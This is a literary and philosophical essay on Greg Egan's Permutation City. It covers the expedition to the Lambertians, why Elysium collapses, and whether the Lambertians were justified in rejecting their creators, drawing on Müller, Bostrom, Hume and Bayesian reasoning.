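In chapter 28, Maria hears about a more serious fault. She has spent five days studying the Lambertians and no longer believes they will ever conclude that somebody made them. At three in the morning she phones Durham and asks why he really woke her. He says he has tried to stop the Autoverse and can't. He also can't slow it down beyond a certain point. He needs Maria because her private share of Elysium borders the processors that run the planet, and he wants to reach them from there without anyone noticing.

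Durham suspects that the rules of the TVC grid, on which all of Elysium runs, are breaking down. He has little evidence, since the experiments he ran during the launch still give the right results wherever he has repeated them. He reasons instead from the Lambertians' situation. He chose the Autoverse partly because it offers no natural origin for the elements, so he assumed that any intelligent creatures there would have to explain their existence by reference to their makers. He hadn't considered that they might find another explanation. He now thinks that if they do, it could override the laws that keep Elysium running.

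Maria suggests leaving the planet alone so that the two versions never meet. Durham answers that the versions must already be in conflict, since he can no longer switch the Autoverse off. He wants to visit the planet and convince the Lambertians that the Elysians created them "before that's no longer the truth".

### The expedition

The Town Meeting has forbidden this contact with the Lambertians, so Durham tells only Repetto, Zemansky and Maria. He has already persuaded thirty-seven other Autoverse scholars to keep busy elsewhere. The four meet in Maria's flat, then move their own programs and a copy of the flat to the far side of Elysium in case the trouble spreads.

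They first try to make one atom appear in the air above a meadow, but the command has no effect. Durham then remembers the outer edge of the Autoverse, where a separate piece of software adds an occasional atom to imitate thin interstellar gas. He can still control that software. He uses it to send in one red atom, then a thousand more, and then a spaceship, the *Ambassador*, whose design has been in the library since the Elysians gave up their plan to pose as aliens. They cross space in it to meet the Lambertians.

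The four's minds keep running in Elysium while they steer human-shaped robots by a beam from the edge of the Autoverse. Only the robots enter the Autoverse, although EBSCO's summary of the novel, *Permutation City by Greg Egan*, says that the four "enter the physical Autoverse". The ship also carries Mouthpiece, a swarm of tiny robots shaped like Lambertians, which Repetto has built to dance on the Elysians' behalf.

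Maria would rather send Mouthpiece ahead, because the human-shaped robots are 180 centimetres tall and the planet has no land animal bigger than a wasp. Repetto assures her that Lambertians don't go into shock at new things, and Durham sees no point in being shy. After they land on the grassland of an equatorial island, she asks Durham what they will do if the Lambertians want a miracle, since the Elysians claim to run this universe but can't break any of its laws. Durham intends to rely on the primordial cloud, because he expects that only a creator could explain its convenient mixture of elements.

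Repetto has chosen a team of Lambertian scientists about three kilometres away, whose ideas range more widely than most. They ignore the robots, which stop about twenty metres from them, but respond to Mouthpiece immediately.

Mouthpiece opens with a pattern of interlocking figure eights to signal that it has a message, and the Lambertians line up to receive it. It then presents Durham and Repetto's theory that somebody created the world five billion years ago as a cellular automaton, with the primordial cloud already in place. The theory includes a white lie, because the Elysians skipped the two billion years in which the planets were supposed to have formed. They plan to correct the lie later.

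The Lambertians copy the dance almost perfectly, which shows that they have read the message, though not yet that they believe it. Then they break off and form what looks like a rippling black carpet. Repetto translates this as a request for the rest of the theory, a description of the universe in which somebody created the automaton.

Durham hadn't planned to tell them this, but he is delighted, because he thinks the Lambertians will help hold Elysium together if they accept the rules of the TVC universe. He orders Repetto to translate the rules, and Mouthpiece starts a new dance. Zemansky points out that the Lambertians haven't accepted anything so far. They have only said that the first part makes no sense on its own, and they might ask about the physics of Earth next. Durham says he'll explain everything back to the Big Bang if he has to.

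### The refusal

He never gets the chance. The Lambertians begin to follow the new dance, lose track of it, and send back a different pattern, a sphere with waves running across it from pole to pole. Repetto's software can't interpret this and has to search thousands of years of records for the few earlier times it appeared. When the translation arrives, Repetto warns Durham that he may not want to hear it.

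The Lambertians have answered that the TVC rules are false, because a system that followed them would last forever. Durham protests that the Lambertians have used infinite quantities in their mathematics for thousands of years. Repetto replies that they use those quantities only as a step in certain calculations. None of their models leads to an infinite result, and most teams would never try to communicate one that did, which is why the Lambertians' answer is so rare.

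By this point the Elysians have claimed that somebody made the Lambertians' world and started it with the cloud in place, and that it runs inside a universe that will keep growing forever. These claims are separate, since somebody could have made the same world on a machine that will one day stop. When the Lambertians had heard only the first claim, they asked for more. Their stated objection is to the endless universe, and they reject the rest of the story because it leads there. They never say that the idea of a creator is absurd in itself.

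Durham proposes to go home, study the history of infinity in Lambertian thought, and come back with a way round the problem. The Elysians had thousands of years to do this beforehand, and the information was in their own records, but they had expected to explain a cellular automaton and hadn't prepared to defend the idea of eternity.

### The field equations

Maria and Durham discover the Lambertians' own answer only in chapter 32, when they look through the last data from the planet as Elysium falls apart. A team of Lambertians has found a set of field equations, which describe how quantities that have a value at every point in space vary and affect one another. The equations have thirty-two stable solutions, one for each kind of atom. They also predict that at high enough temperatures matter will appear spontaneously, in exactly the proportions needed for the primordial cloud.

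The theory answers both of the Lambertians' questions. It explains why their world has these atoms and why the cloud contained so much of each, without a creator or anything else outside the Autoverse. Repetto had assured the Town Meeting that no such answer existed. The equations have nothing to do with the cellular automaton that the Elysians programmed. Maria finds them far more complex than the automaton's rules, though strangely elegant, and is sure she could never have invented them. The dance has succeeded, and other teams are adopting the theory.

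Summaries of the novel sometimes get the order of events wrong. According to EBSCO, the Lambertians refuse to believe the visitors because they already have "perfectly satisfactory explanations" that need no creators. But Durham set out because the Lambertians had no clear alternative yet, and the team in the meadow mentions only infinity. Egan doesn't say exactly when the equations were found, or whether the same team found them.

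Maria wonders how the Lambertians will explain the four humanoid robots left standing in a meadow. Durham supposes they will decide that aliens from a star hidden behind a dust cloud came to spread a needlessly complicated theory. The Elysians had once planned to tell them almost the same story. Farnell calls the reversal "wonderfully ironic", and it is, although it rests on Durham's bleak joke, since the novel never shows what the Lambertians make of the robots.

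### What happens to Elysium

The collapse becomes visible minutes after the refusal. Maria has kept a small window open in the corner of her view, showing the copied flat, and through it she sees the city's golden towers sliding past and melting. She drops to her knees and digs a robot hand into the soil, which feels far more solid than the city. Then all four return to Elysium and watch from the flat as the buildings lose their edges and rush together towards a single point. The parks, forest and foothills follow until the view goes black. A glowing map of the city's software appears in the distance, folds into a tight core with a dimmer shell around it, and drifts away.

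Durham believes nobody was inside the city, because the Elysians' programs run elsewhere even when they visit. He doesn't know about Peer and Kate. In chapter 31 they wander through streets where only the mindless artificial pedestrians remain. To find out whether anyone is coming back, they slow themselves down until more than a hundred trillion years have passed by the Elysians' clock, but nobody comes. The city has stopped growing, so the hidden machine that runs them can now pass through only a finite number of states. Peer realises this makes them mortal again. Kate longs for company, and he offers to turn himself into a thousand or a million separate people. Their story ends when she tells him this would simply mean dying.

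The Elysians, meanwhile, hold a last Town Meeting and give Durham six hours to pack everyone into a new Garden-of-Eden configuration and launch it. He finishes seventeen of the eighteen founders' territories. One of them belongs to Irene Shaw, who hasn't contacted the others since Elysium's original launch and turns out to have seven hundred million descendants.

The eighteenth founder, Thomas Riemann, doesn't answer. He is the Copy of a German banker who killed a woman named Anna in his youth, and he has spent all this time sealed in a private world, reliving the murder. Durham opens a doorway into it, and he and Maria search a large house before finding a naked young man asleep on the lawn. Durham stays to wake him. Maria gets back twenty seconds before the launch, but she sees that the doorway has begun to drift and hesitates to use the control that would put her on board, so the new universe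 launches without either of them.

Maria goes back for Durham, and together they carry the sleeper to the doorway. They can pass through it, but any part of him that crosses the threshold vanishes from their side and is still lying in the house. The doorway then closes and his world floats off into the dark, apparently intact. Maria doesn't know whether the sleeper is dead or just out of reach.

A dark stain on the map of Elysium marks the processors that have stopped responding, and it is still spreading. Durham tells Maria to escape alone with what is left of the launch data. He says he has had enough after twenty-five lives and means to kill himself before everything is gone. She reminds him angrily that he can choose how he feels. His face freezes for a moment, and then he beams at her and agrees to come. Farnell counts this as Durham's death and the birth of a "software child" with his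 memories. Maria suspects the same but can't tell, and Durham promises to explain in the next life.

Maria is still preparing their launch when Part Two ends. The epilogue returns to Sydney in November 2052, where the Maria who never left Earth lays flowers for her parents and for Durham, then leaves to help repair a burst sewer. Egan never shows whether anyone woke up in either of the new universes.

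## Why does Elysium fall apart when its creators are disbelieved?

Durham has an explanation ready before anything visibly goes wrong. He gives most of it in chapter 28, when he tells Maria that he can no longer stop the Autoverse. She supplies the rest in chapter 32, while Elysium is disappearing around them. Neither of them sets it out in order, but put together it runs roughly like this:

1. No machine or level of simulation is more real than another. According to the dust theory, a world exists because its pattern exists, whatever happens to be computing it.
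2. A world with conscious beings in it lasts for as long as their experiences fit into a pattern that makes sense.
3. When two connected worlds require incompatible explanations, the more coherent explanation wins, and the laws of the other world give way.
4. Planet Lambert is more coherent than Elysium, because everything on the planet follows one set of laws, while Elysium is a patchwork.
5. The Lambertians have found an explanation of their world that has no place for Elysium.

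So the Lambertians' explanation displaces the one that includes Elysium, and the rules that keep Elysium running stop working.

Maria first objects that this is like a virtual-reality program changing real physics to keep itself consistent. Thousands of Copies lived in such programs on Earth, she says, and it never happened. Durham asks in reply which is more like the real world, Elysium or the Autoverse. The Elysians have approximate bodies, and most of them live in private fantasies. The physical laws of their environments contradict each other, and themselves, "a billion times a day". Everything runs on the TVC grid, whose rules are consistent, but layers of software hide those rules from the Elysians. Every event on Planet Lambert, by contrast, has followed from the same laws for three billion years.

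Durham's answer has merit because it explains why Earth was safe. On Earth the host was coherent and its guests were a patchwork, whereas Elysium is a patchwork hosting a coherent world. But Durham has explained only which world would prevail in a conflict, not why two worlds with different explanations should conflict at all.

### The evidence for a conflict

His evidence consists mostly of commands that no longer work. In chapter 30 he raises the Autoverse's clock rate by half and brings it back down in small steps, but he can't get it below where it started. Zemansky points out that slowing the planet down amounts to speeding Elysium up, so the limit could equally be on how fast the Autoverse can run Elysium. She thinks neither world is the fixed one any more, and compares this to a principle of relativity. She doesn't think Elysium has become a program inside the Autoverse.

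Conscious inhabitants seem to determine whether the Elysians can alter the Autoverse. When the Elysians rehearsed landings thousands of years earlier, they recreated the lifeless planetary system and put the ship into empty space wherever they liked. With Lambertians on the planet, Durham can't place a single atom above a meadow. Maria concludes that the lifeless Autoverse was only a simulation and that the Lambertians have changed that.

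However, the damage begins before the theory that supposedly causes it. When Durham says he fears what a rival Lambertian theory might do to the TVC rules, his controls have already failed, and Maria can still reply that the Lambertians haven't settled on any theory. Perhaps the planet's uniform laws are enough to cause the damage without a theory. That seems the more natural reading, but it makes the expedition pointless, because changing the Lambertians' minds wouldn't change their planet's laws.

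The city melts minutes after the Lambertians refuse the message, and Maria later thinks of the visit as having "catalyzed the whole disaster". The text probably supports only the claim that the visit sped up a collapse already under way, as a catalyst would.

### Maria's principle

After reading the Lambertians' field equations, Maria says that a universe with conscious beings either "makes sense of itself on its own terms, as a self-contained whole" or doesn't make sense at all. She concludes that there can never be gods. Farnell quotes a 1994 interview in which Egan said that the book's cosmology "turns the idea of a creator into a logical impossibility".

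Maria has been moving towards this since chapter 28, where she finds she can't think of the Lambertians as depending on her. If she had given the first bacterium a differently shaped enzyme, she would have seen another biosphere on her screen. But she believes the Lambertians would have lived the same lives anyway, assembling themselves from the dust. On this view, she never brought them into existence, and her decisions determined only which world she saw.

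That is reasonable given the dust theory, but "makes sense of itself" is ambiguous. It could mean that a universe follows consistent laws, or that somebody inside it has worked those laws out. Planet Lambert existed for billions of years before anyone on it had any theories, so understanding can't be necessary. But if consistent laws are enough, the Lambertians' opinion of their visitors makes no difference to either world.

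The principle also applies to Elysium, which Durham launched from Earth. If no universe owes its existence to a maker, Elysium never owed its own to him, and it either made sense on its own terms from the start or never did. It ran for seven thousand years, and it is hard to see how another species could stop it from making sense by deciding that Elysium's physics was absurd.

### Why the planet could simply leave

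Suppose Maria is right that Planet Lambert has its own laws, needs nobody to run it and would carry on if every processor in Elysium stopped. That would mean only that the Elysians can't control it, and perhaps can't watch it any longer. Maria partly recognizes this. While Durham is trying to break in, she hopes he will fail, because Elysium might then be equally safe from the planet and the two worlds could continue "on their separate ways".

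The novel already contains a world that left its host without harming it. Elysium started on Earth's computers and went on without them. A defender of Durham could answer that the Elysians never denied that Earth existed, and that Earth's physics was too coherent for a few Copies to disturb. Both points are fair, but neither explains why a departing world should destroy the one it leaves.

In his 1998 review *Simulated Leibniz*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi raises a related objection to the launch, that by the dust hypothesis the universe Durham wants to start "already exists, whatever you do in this one". He thinks the storytelling is strong enough to carry readers past this problem.

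The same reasoning ought to protect Elysium when the TVC grid breaks down. If everyone's next moment existed somewhere in the dust when the computers on Earth stopped, it should exist there this time too. The Elysians' escape plan relies on this, since they start their new universe on the failing grid and expect it to outlast the grid.

One world could destroy another only if they competed for something scarce. The dust theory allows the same events to belong to any number of patterns at once, so the events that make up one world are still available to its neighbour. The nearest thing to scarcity in the novel is Zemansky's idea that the Autoverse can provide only limited computing for Elysium, which she offers as a way of looking at the clock problem, without claiming that it is literally true.

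### Egan's verdict and the problem of order

Egan agrees that the ending doesn't follow from the theory. In his 2007 answers to readers, he writes that it conflicts with the "pure" version, under which every pattern containing observers should continue. He adds that the theory arguably allows any set of experiences, including those of people who watch their universe fall apart. That would technically allow the ending, but he says it wasn't what he intended. He meant the struggle between Elysium and the Autoverse as an attempt, "admittedly not very rigorous", to suggest a deeper principle that the Elysians didn't yet understand. Maria makes the same suggestion in the novel, when she tells Durham that deeper rules must determine which explanations hold and which dissolve, and begs him to help her look for them.

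He wanted such a principle because he thought the real world was too orderly for the theory, but he could never say precisely what was missing.

Other readers had reached this point by April 2000, when they discussed the novel on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in life extension and mind uploading. In *Re: Permutation City*, Geoff Smith (2000) offered a "very simple" disproof based on probability. Since few dust worlds would be consistent and he found himself in one that was, he judged the theory unlikely, though still possible. Under the same subject line, Anders Sandberg (2000) said he liked a related idea, that every consistent mathematical structure exists, but he didn't accept that consciousness was necessary, or that better and worse explanations could have the effects they have in the book. Hal Finney (2000) replied that he agreed there were problems with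 what he called the "takeover of reality", but he was more bothered that Durham had arrived at the theory through personal experience.

Of these objections, Sandberg's is the most damaging to the collapse argument. He granted that a launched universe could exist and continue, but he saw no reason why one universe should displace another by being easier to explain, and the novel doesn't give one.

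A common reply to Smith's argument, that he should count observers instead of worlds, fails unless lawful worlds are also given more weight in some other way. The reply relies on the fact that life can evolve in a lawful world and fill it with observers, whereas a random world is unlikely to contain even one for a moment. But suppose that a lawful world holds 10²⁴ observers and each chaotic arrangement holds only one. If just eighty yes-or-no details of that one observer's surroundings can vary freely, there are 2⁸⁰ chaotic arrangements, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, so the chaotic observers already outnumber the lawful ones. Real surroundings have vastly more than eighty details.

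### Weighing worlds by simplicity

One proposal weights each world by the length of its shortest description, halving the weight for every extra bit. Eighty free details still produce 2⁸⁰ times as many chaotic arrangements, but a typical one takes about eighty more bits to describe and so gets 2⁸⁰ times less weight. The greater number of chaotic worlds therefore doesn't increase their total weight. Their descriptions also have to specify the observer, whom a lawful world can produce from its rules.

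This looks like a good candidate for the missing principle. It favours worlds with simple, uniform laws over patchworks, as Durham feared, but it doesn't affect Elysium in the way he was afraid it would.

Suppose that it takes *K* bits to describe the Autoverse on its own, including its rules and starting state, and *K* + 100 bits to describe the Autoverse running inside Elysium. The real difference would be far more than 100 bits, because Elysium contains the scanned brains of its founders. Even so, the Autoverse on its own outweighs the hosted one by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, to one. Until the robots land, a Lambertian's experiences are the same in both, so a Lambertian who weighed worlds this way would be almost certain that nobody was running the planet.

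An Elysian remembers the city, the Town Meetings and other Elysians, none of which exists in the solitary Autoverse. An Elysian therefore can't be living in that world, however simple it is. This makes the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ irrelevant, because an Elysian has to compare only the worlds that contain Elysium. If any of those worlds continues, the Elysians can go on living there.

A low weight also doesn't gradually destroy a world. If being hard to describe could destroy Elysium, it would not have lasted seven thousand years, because the launched universe was just as complicated when Durham first woke up in it as when the towers melted.

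### What Müller's theory says about simulated observers

The physicist Markus Müller has worked out a theory of this kind in detail. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, starts from an observer's state, by which he means all the information in the observer's memory and present perceptions, written as a string of bits. He doesn't assume that an outside world exists. His one postulate is, roughly, that the next state is more likely the more easily a computer program could produce it from the present one. In effect, an observer's future is a blend of the futures in all computable worlds, and each world contributes to the blend in proportion to

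2^(−*K*) × *P*

Here *K* is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the observer's experiences by way of that world, and *P* is the probability that the world assigned to everything the observer has experienced so far. When one simple world fits the observer's past much better than the others do, it dominates the blend, and the observer seems to live in a place with stable laws. Müller proves a version of this for observers who keep gathering information forever and never forget anything.

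In this theory, the number of copies of an observer doesn't affect what the observer should expect next. He imagines a man called Bob, living on an ordinary planet in a universe so large that 10⁹⁰ random fluctuations reproduce Bob's exact state, each about to experience something bizarre. The theory says Bob should expect his ordinary life to continue, even though counting copies would favor something bizarre. A program that tracks one of the fluctuations must either produce Bob's state by an extraordinary fluke or contain a complete description of it, and either way it gets very little weight. This is at least a precise answer to the puzzle about order.

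Müller calls a simulation of people closed if it runs from its original program with nothing but random input, and open if it takes in information from outside. He says a closed simulation "merely displays" its world. In his view, what its inhabitants can expect depends on the mathematical fact that a simple process generates their experiences, and switching a computer on or off doesn't change that fact. He concludes that running a closed simulation of torture would harm nobody, just as watching a war documentary doesn't harm the soldiers in it, but this relies on accepting his postulate.

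For most of its history, Planet Lambert is nearly closed to outside influence. The Elysians watch without interfering, and the few atoms that enter at the border imitate a random drift of gas. His theory therefore supports Maria's belief that the Lambertians never depended on her. It doesn't support the collapse, because an Elysian's prospects depend on that Elysian's own state, which doesn't include what a distant swarm of Lambertians thinks about infinity.

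In Müller's theory, even physically destroying the grid wouldn't end the Elysians' experiences. If a meteorite kills Bob in somebody else's world, that world stops being relevant to him and he passes into some other state. Müller can't yet say what Bob would experience, but suspects that Bob might lose most of his memory.

The expedition opens the simulation to outside information, and here Müller's theory predicts the opposite of what happens in the novel. Müller argues that if information keeps flowing in, the simplest account of the inhabitants' experiences eventually has to include the outside world, and the people outside gain real influence over them.

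Suppose, using the earlier figures, that each visit from Elysium adds 30 bits to the solitary description, which has to list the visit as an unexplained fact, and adds nothing to the description that already includes Elysium. After three visits the solitary description is still shorter, at *K* + 90 bits against *K* + 100. After four it is *K* + 120 bits, and the weights favour Elysium by 2²⁰, or about a million to one.

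So Durham may have been right that contact could tie the planet to Elysium, but the visits themselves would do this, whether or not they persuaded anybody. One landing was probably not enough, since Müller expects the change to be gradual and thinks a little interference may leave a simulation effectively closed. All of this is speculative, and he admits nobody can directly test what a simulated mind experiences.

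### What seems to survive

Some events in the last chapters look more like separation than destruction. The map of the city's software looks closed and self-contained as it drifts away, and for Peer and Kate, still inside, the city goes on. When Riemann's world floats off, Maria says that it was holding together, as if its own logic had taken precedence and it no longer needed Elysium. Durham tells her he doesn't believe it. The dark stain on the map of Elysium marks only processors that have stopped responding, so from outside, a region that had separated would look the same as one that had been destroyed.

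Peer's lost month fits this pattern too. Just before he vanished from the system in chapter 27, he decided that his memories spoiled his new life as a Victorian naturalist. He began to invent a false past for himself, one that would explain his surroundings and belong to a person who had never heard of Peer. Egan gives no cause for the disappearance, but it resembles what happens later to the city and to Riemann. In each case a small, self-consistent world separates from the computer running it, and Planet Lambert would be the largest example.

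On this reading, Elysium falls apart because it was always a collection of private worlds on a grid that none of them needed. This fits Maria's principle much better than a battle does. But it doesn't explain why the towers melt, or why Maria says that the Lambertians are destroying Elysium. It also doesn't explain why worlds that had stayed together for seven thousand years all start to separate within a few hours.

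### Farnell's rival reading

Farnell attributes the collapse to a contest between two kinds of digital being. The Copies represent an older style of artificial intelligence, in which programmers imitate a mind from the top down, while the Lambertians represent artificial life, which grows from simple rules. He calls the Copies "non-bodies" because they live in scenery they can't deeply affect and their injuries have no lasting consequences. The Lambertians' bodies evolved together with their surroundings, and he thinks their world takes over because this makes it real in a way that Elysium isn't. He concludes that the novel settles the debate in favour of artificial life.

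There is good evidence for the contrast. Durham himself calls the Elysians' bodies "ad hoc approximations" and their cities wallpaper. In a scene in Riemann's house, bodies matter again in a world that seems to be holding together. As that world begins to break away, Durham crashes out of an upstairs window and sprains his ankle, and neither he nor Maria can override the limits of an ordinary human body.

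But having a body doesn't set the Lambertians apart, because they are patterns on the same grid as the Copies. Farnell describes their bodies as "digital in form yet analog in nature", but nothing in the Autoverse is analog, since every cell holds one of a fixed set of values. He also borrows the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that consciousness needs something no algorithm can supply, which would count against the Lambertians as much as the Copies. Durham worries about the uniformity of the Lambertians' laws, and the Elysians could have that too if they rebuilt themselves in Autoverse chemistry. In the meadow he sarcastically asks Maria whether she wants them all to do so and live on the planet, and she replies that she has seen worse places.

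Farnell also reads the collapse as a rejection of immortality, though he grants that the Copies' fate remains "equivocal" because the new universes might work. He suggests that only the Lambertians can hope to live for ever. Their prospects in the novel are rather poor, since individual Lambertians know they will die and Durham says their sun will freeze in another billion years. The abandoned city, with its painted sky and mindless pedestrians, is still running after a hundred trillion years.

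## Were the Lambertians justified in rejecting their creators' account?

The Lambertians rejected an account that was, in the ordinary historical sense, mostly true. The Elysians did choose the rules of Planet Lambert, lay out its planetary system and design its first organism. The Lambertians could still have been reasonable to reject the account, depending on what they could have observed and how much reason they had to trust the visitors. Durham's fear that disbelief might change the facts doesn't affect whether they were justified, because they had never heard of it.

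### Clues inside the world

A simulation that never departs from its rules gives its inhabitants few signs that anyone is running it. Even if the Lambertians had worked out that their space is a grid of cells, a grid doesn't obviously need a builder any more than smooth space does. The same would be true of a grid in our own universe. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage suggested that if space were a cubic grid, the most energetic cosmic rays might favour directions that line up with it. Such a pattern would only be evidence for the grid.

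Durham relies instead on the primordial cloud's "convenient amounts of each element". In a universe with countless planets, nobody needs a maker to explain why one of them suits life, because living things will find themselves wherever conditions happen to be right. The Lambertians can't use that explanation so easily, since they can see only one sun. For them, a cloud that suits life is some evidence of a maker who wanted life, but it is fairly weak, because many different mixtures would satisfy such a maker and the Lambertians want to know why their cloud had exactly the amounts it did.

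The Lambertians would find a better clue at the edge of their universe. When Maria designed the Autoverse planet, she considered a space that was finite but had no edge, like the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions. Sunlight would have circled back within hours and overheated the planet, so she kept a border, where light disappears and separate software sends in faint radiation and stray atoms. No Autoverse law describes what lies on the other side. The expedition's ship enters 150,000 kilometres above the plane of the planets' orbits, less than half the distance from the Earth to the Moon. A probe could have flown there and recorded atoms arriving from nowhere, but the Lambertians, who haven't invented the wheel, couldn't have built one.

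### What the visit was worth

The expedition shows the Lambertians a spaceship, four giant robots, a radio beam from an empty part of the sky and a swarm of machines that can dance. None of this breaks a law of their world. "The ship proves nothing," Maria tells Durham. The ship, the *Ambassador*, is worse than no proof, because it dates from the Elysians' old plan to pose as aliens and was meant to support that false story.

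Bayes's rule is a way of working out how far evidence like this should change someone's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Once the Elysian visitors have landed, a Lambertian has two main explanations to compare. The visitors may run the world from outside, as they claim, or they may come from an unseen part of the same universe. Both require something no Lambertian has seen, but an unseen star would be another thing of a familiar kind, whereas the visitors' account requires a second universe with different laws. Suppose, then, that a cautious Lambertian starts with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 that the visitors run the world.

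Suppose also that real creators would announce themselves half the time, and that other visitors would make the same claim, by fraud or honest mistake, one time in a thousand. The claim is then 500 times as likely to be made if it is true as if it is false. Hearing it raises the odds that it is true to 1 to 2,000, so the Lambertian can give the testimony great weight and still be almost certain that it is false.

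Suppose the Lambertian picks a spot above the meadow and asks the visitors to make an atom appear there out of nothing, which Autoverse law forbids. If real controllers would succeed nine times in ten and impostors would fake it one time in a thousand, each success raises the odds that the visitors are real controllers 900-fold.

| Evidence so far | Odds that the visitors run the world | Probability |
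|---|---|---|
| None beyond the landing | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| The visitors' claim | 1 to 2,000 | 0.05% |
| One atom made on request | 9 to 20 | 31% |
| A second atom, tested independently | 405 to 1 | 99.8% |

The second test helps this much only if a trick that worked the first time wouldn't automatically work again. If there is one chance in 10,000 that impostors have a device that can fake every test, the tests can't multiply the odds by more than 10,000, however many times the visitors succeed, so the odds stop at 5 to 1. Different teams would therefore need to choose different places and ask for different violations.

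The philosopher David Hume made a similar point about independent sources in "Of Miracles" (1748). He argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Yet he thought people should believe in eight days of worldwide darkness if authors in every language recorded it and travellers from every country told the same story. The Elysians fall far short of this standard, because the four robots and the swarm all came from one ship and repeated one message, so they count as only one source.

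The creators would also have failed the test, since Durham has already tried to create one atom above the meadow and failed. The Lambertians would have found it very hard to tell creators who had lost control of a world from visitors who had never controlled it. On the figures above, a failure on request would have lowered the odds that the creators' account was true from 1:2,000 to about 1:20,000, so the Lambertians would have moved further from the truth by reasoning correctly.

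Durham might have done better to offer the Lambertians information. The Elysians' spy software still monitors the whole planet, so the visitors could have told one team what another team across the sea was dancing that morning, then waited for messengers to confirm it. They could have done this repeatedly without breaking any physical law. It wouldn't have proved that the Elysians made the planet, since aliens with cameras in orbit could perhaps do the same, but it would have given the Lambertians some reason to trust what the visitors told them next.

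### Where the starting odds come from

All of this depends on the figure of 1 to 1,000,000, which is invented. A Lambertian who started at 1 to 100 would reach 5 to 1 in favour of the visitors on their testimony alone.

Nick Bostrom gave a reason for some people to start much higher in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He asked what fraction of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations that advanced civilisations run of their own ancestors. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that go on to run such simulations, and let *N* be the average number of simulated histories each of them runs. If every history contains about the same number of people, the simulated fraction is

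*pN* ÷ (*pN* + 1)

If one civilisation in 10,000 runs a million histories, *pN* is 100, and about 99 per cent of these people are simulated. Bostrom concluded only that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations reach the necessary technology, almost none that reach it run such histories, or we are almost certainly simulated.

The Lambertians have no basis for estimating either number. They have never seen a computer, let alone a mind running on one, and Planet Lambert isn't a replica of anyone's past. The Elysians, by contrast, know from their own case that computers can run minds. This is a point in favour of the old resolution that the Contact Group wanted to overturn, because building computers would have given the Lambertians a reason of their own to think a world like theirs could be somebody's program.

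### A maker and an endless universe

The Lambertians argued that the TVC rules must be false because a system that followed them would last forever, and they rejected the rest of the message as well. If the message is a single claim, one false part does make the whole claim false, but the other parts may still be true. The Lambertians could have been created even if the TVC rules were false.

The two parts of the account also rest on different evidence. Maria remembers designing the bacterium, and the library holds the records of what happened next. But nobody has observed an endless universe. Elysium has run for seven thousand years, and its inhabitants inferred from its rules that it would never stop. Within minutes of the Lambertians' refusal, they had reason to doubt that inference. So the Lambertians may have picked out the point their visitors knew least about.

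Catching a witness in one mistake is a good reason to trust the witness less. The Lambertians would have had another reason if they had spotted the white lie about how their planets formed, a subject they knew extremely well. Perhaps the creators' testimony should then have multiplied the odds of a maker by 50 instead of 500. It would still have counted slightly in favour of a maker, whereas the Lambertians treated the idea as refuted.

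David Hilbert, a respected mathematician on Earth, had an objection to infinity similar to the Lambertians'. In his lecture *On the Infinite* (1925), he held that infinity is indispensable in mathematics but nowhere to be found in nature, which is close to the Lambertians' own practice. But a rule for how each cell changes doesn't normally include an instruction to stop. This applies to both the Autoverse and the TVC grid, and it seems to apply to the Lambertians' own law of gravity. Egan doesn't explain how their model of the planets avoids endless orbits.

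A better defence is that the Lambertians' sense of a good theory has an excellent record. It led them to the laws of motion after about ten years' work. But they built this record by studying mites, populations, planets and chemicals, which are all finite and belong to their own world, so it gives them very little evidence about what another universe can be like.

### Who made the maker?

Before raising any objections, the Lambertians asked for a description of their supposed creators' universe. Hume had given a reason to ask this sort of question in Part IV of his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779. One speaker, Cleanthes, believes that the order of the world shows that a mind designed it. Philo, the sceptic, answers that a mind is itself an orderly arrangement of ideas, so it needs explaining just as much. If our explanation can stop at the mind, he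 says, it might as well stop at the material world.

Durham is prepared to explain the Autoverse by Elysium, Elysium by Earth, and Earth by the Big Bang. Each step gives the Lambertians another world to account for, and the last is no easier to explain than the cloud they asked about.

Cleanthes sensibly replies that people ordinarily accept a cause without knowing what caused it. For three hundred years, the Lambertians themselves treated the thirty-two kinds of atom as basic and needing no explanation, and their chemistry did not suffer. It therefore seems unfair for them to reject makers for being unexplained.

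But Philo anticipated this. He allows scientists to explain particular events by general causes that remain mysterious, because one such cause covers many events. He objects to explaining one particular thing by another that is just as hard to account for. The atoms meet his standard, since thirty-two kinds explain all of Lambertian chemistry. The Elysians would mainly explain the contents of a single cloud, and they are far more complicated than the cloud. I think this is the Lambertians' best argument, but it shows only that a maker is an unsatisfying explanation, and such an explanation can still be true.

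The Lambertians' case is much stronger once they have their field equations. Maria notices that these are more complicated than the rules of the Autoverse, so the Elysians' account would win if only the simplicity of the basic rules counted. But the Autoverse rules don't determine how much of each element there should be. The Elysians have to add the cloud separately, then themselves and everything their own existence depends on. The Lambertians' equations produce both the atoms and the cloud and need nothing else.

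The theory also fits all thirty-two amounts remarkably well, which means it gets thirty-one independent ratios right. If a wrong theory had one chance in a hundred of getting each ratio right, its chance of getting all of them right would be 1 in 10⁶². A Lambertian who saw such a match, and knew that nobody had adjusted the theory to produce it, would have very strong reason to believe the theory. This justifies the Lambertians who learned the equations and went on disbelieving in creators, but it can't justify the refusal in the meadow, because nothing in the novel shows that the team there knew the equations.

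### How a good theory can be wrong

Maria had worried before anyone set out that the Lambertians might settle on a wrong theory that fitted all the data. This was unusually likely on Planet Lambert, because its makers gave it traces of a past it never had. In *Omphalos* (1857), the English naturalist Philip Henry Gosse suggested that God had created the Earth in working order, with signs of earlier times, such as growth rings in trees that had never been saplings. Few people accepted this, but it would have been roughly right about Planet Lambert. The Lambertians skilfully infer from the planets that a cloud collapsed to form them, but no such cloud ever collapsed inside the Autoverse.

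The field equations are a stranger problem, because Maria set the amounts in the cloud without knowing that any such equations existed. If her account is the whole truth, the equations match her choices either by an enormous coincidence or because they contain enough adjustable numbers to fit almost anything. Egan doesn't tell us how many they contain. He probably intends a third explanation, that the world no longer depends on what she chose. Outside a novel, a match that good would be a strong reason to doubt that anyone had picked the amounts by hand.

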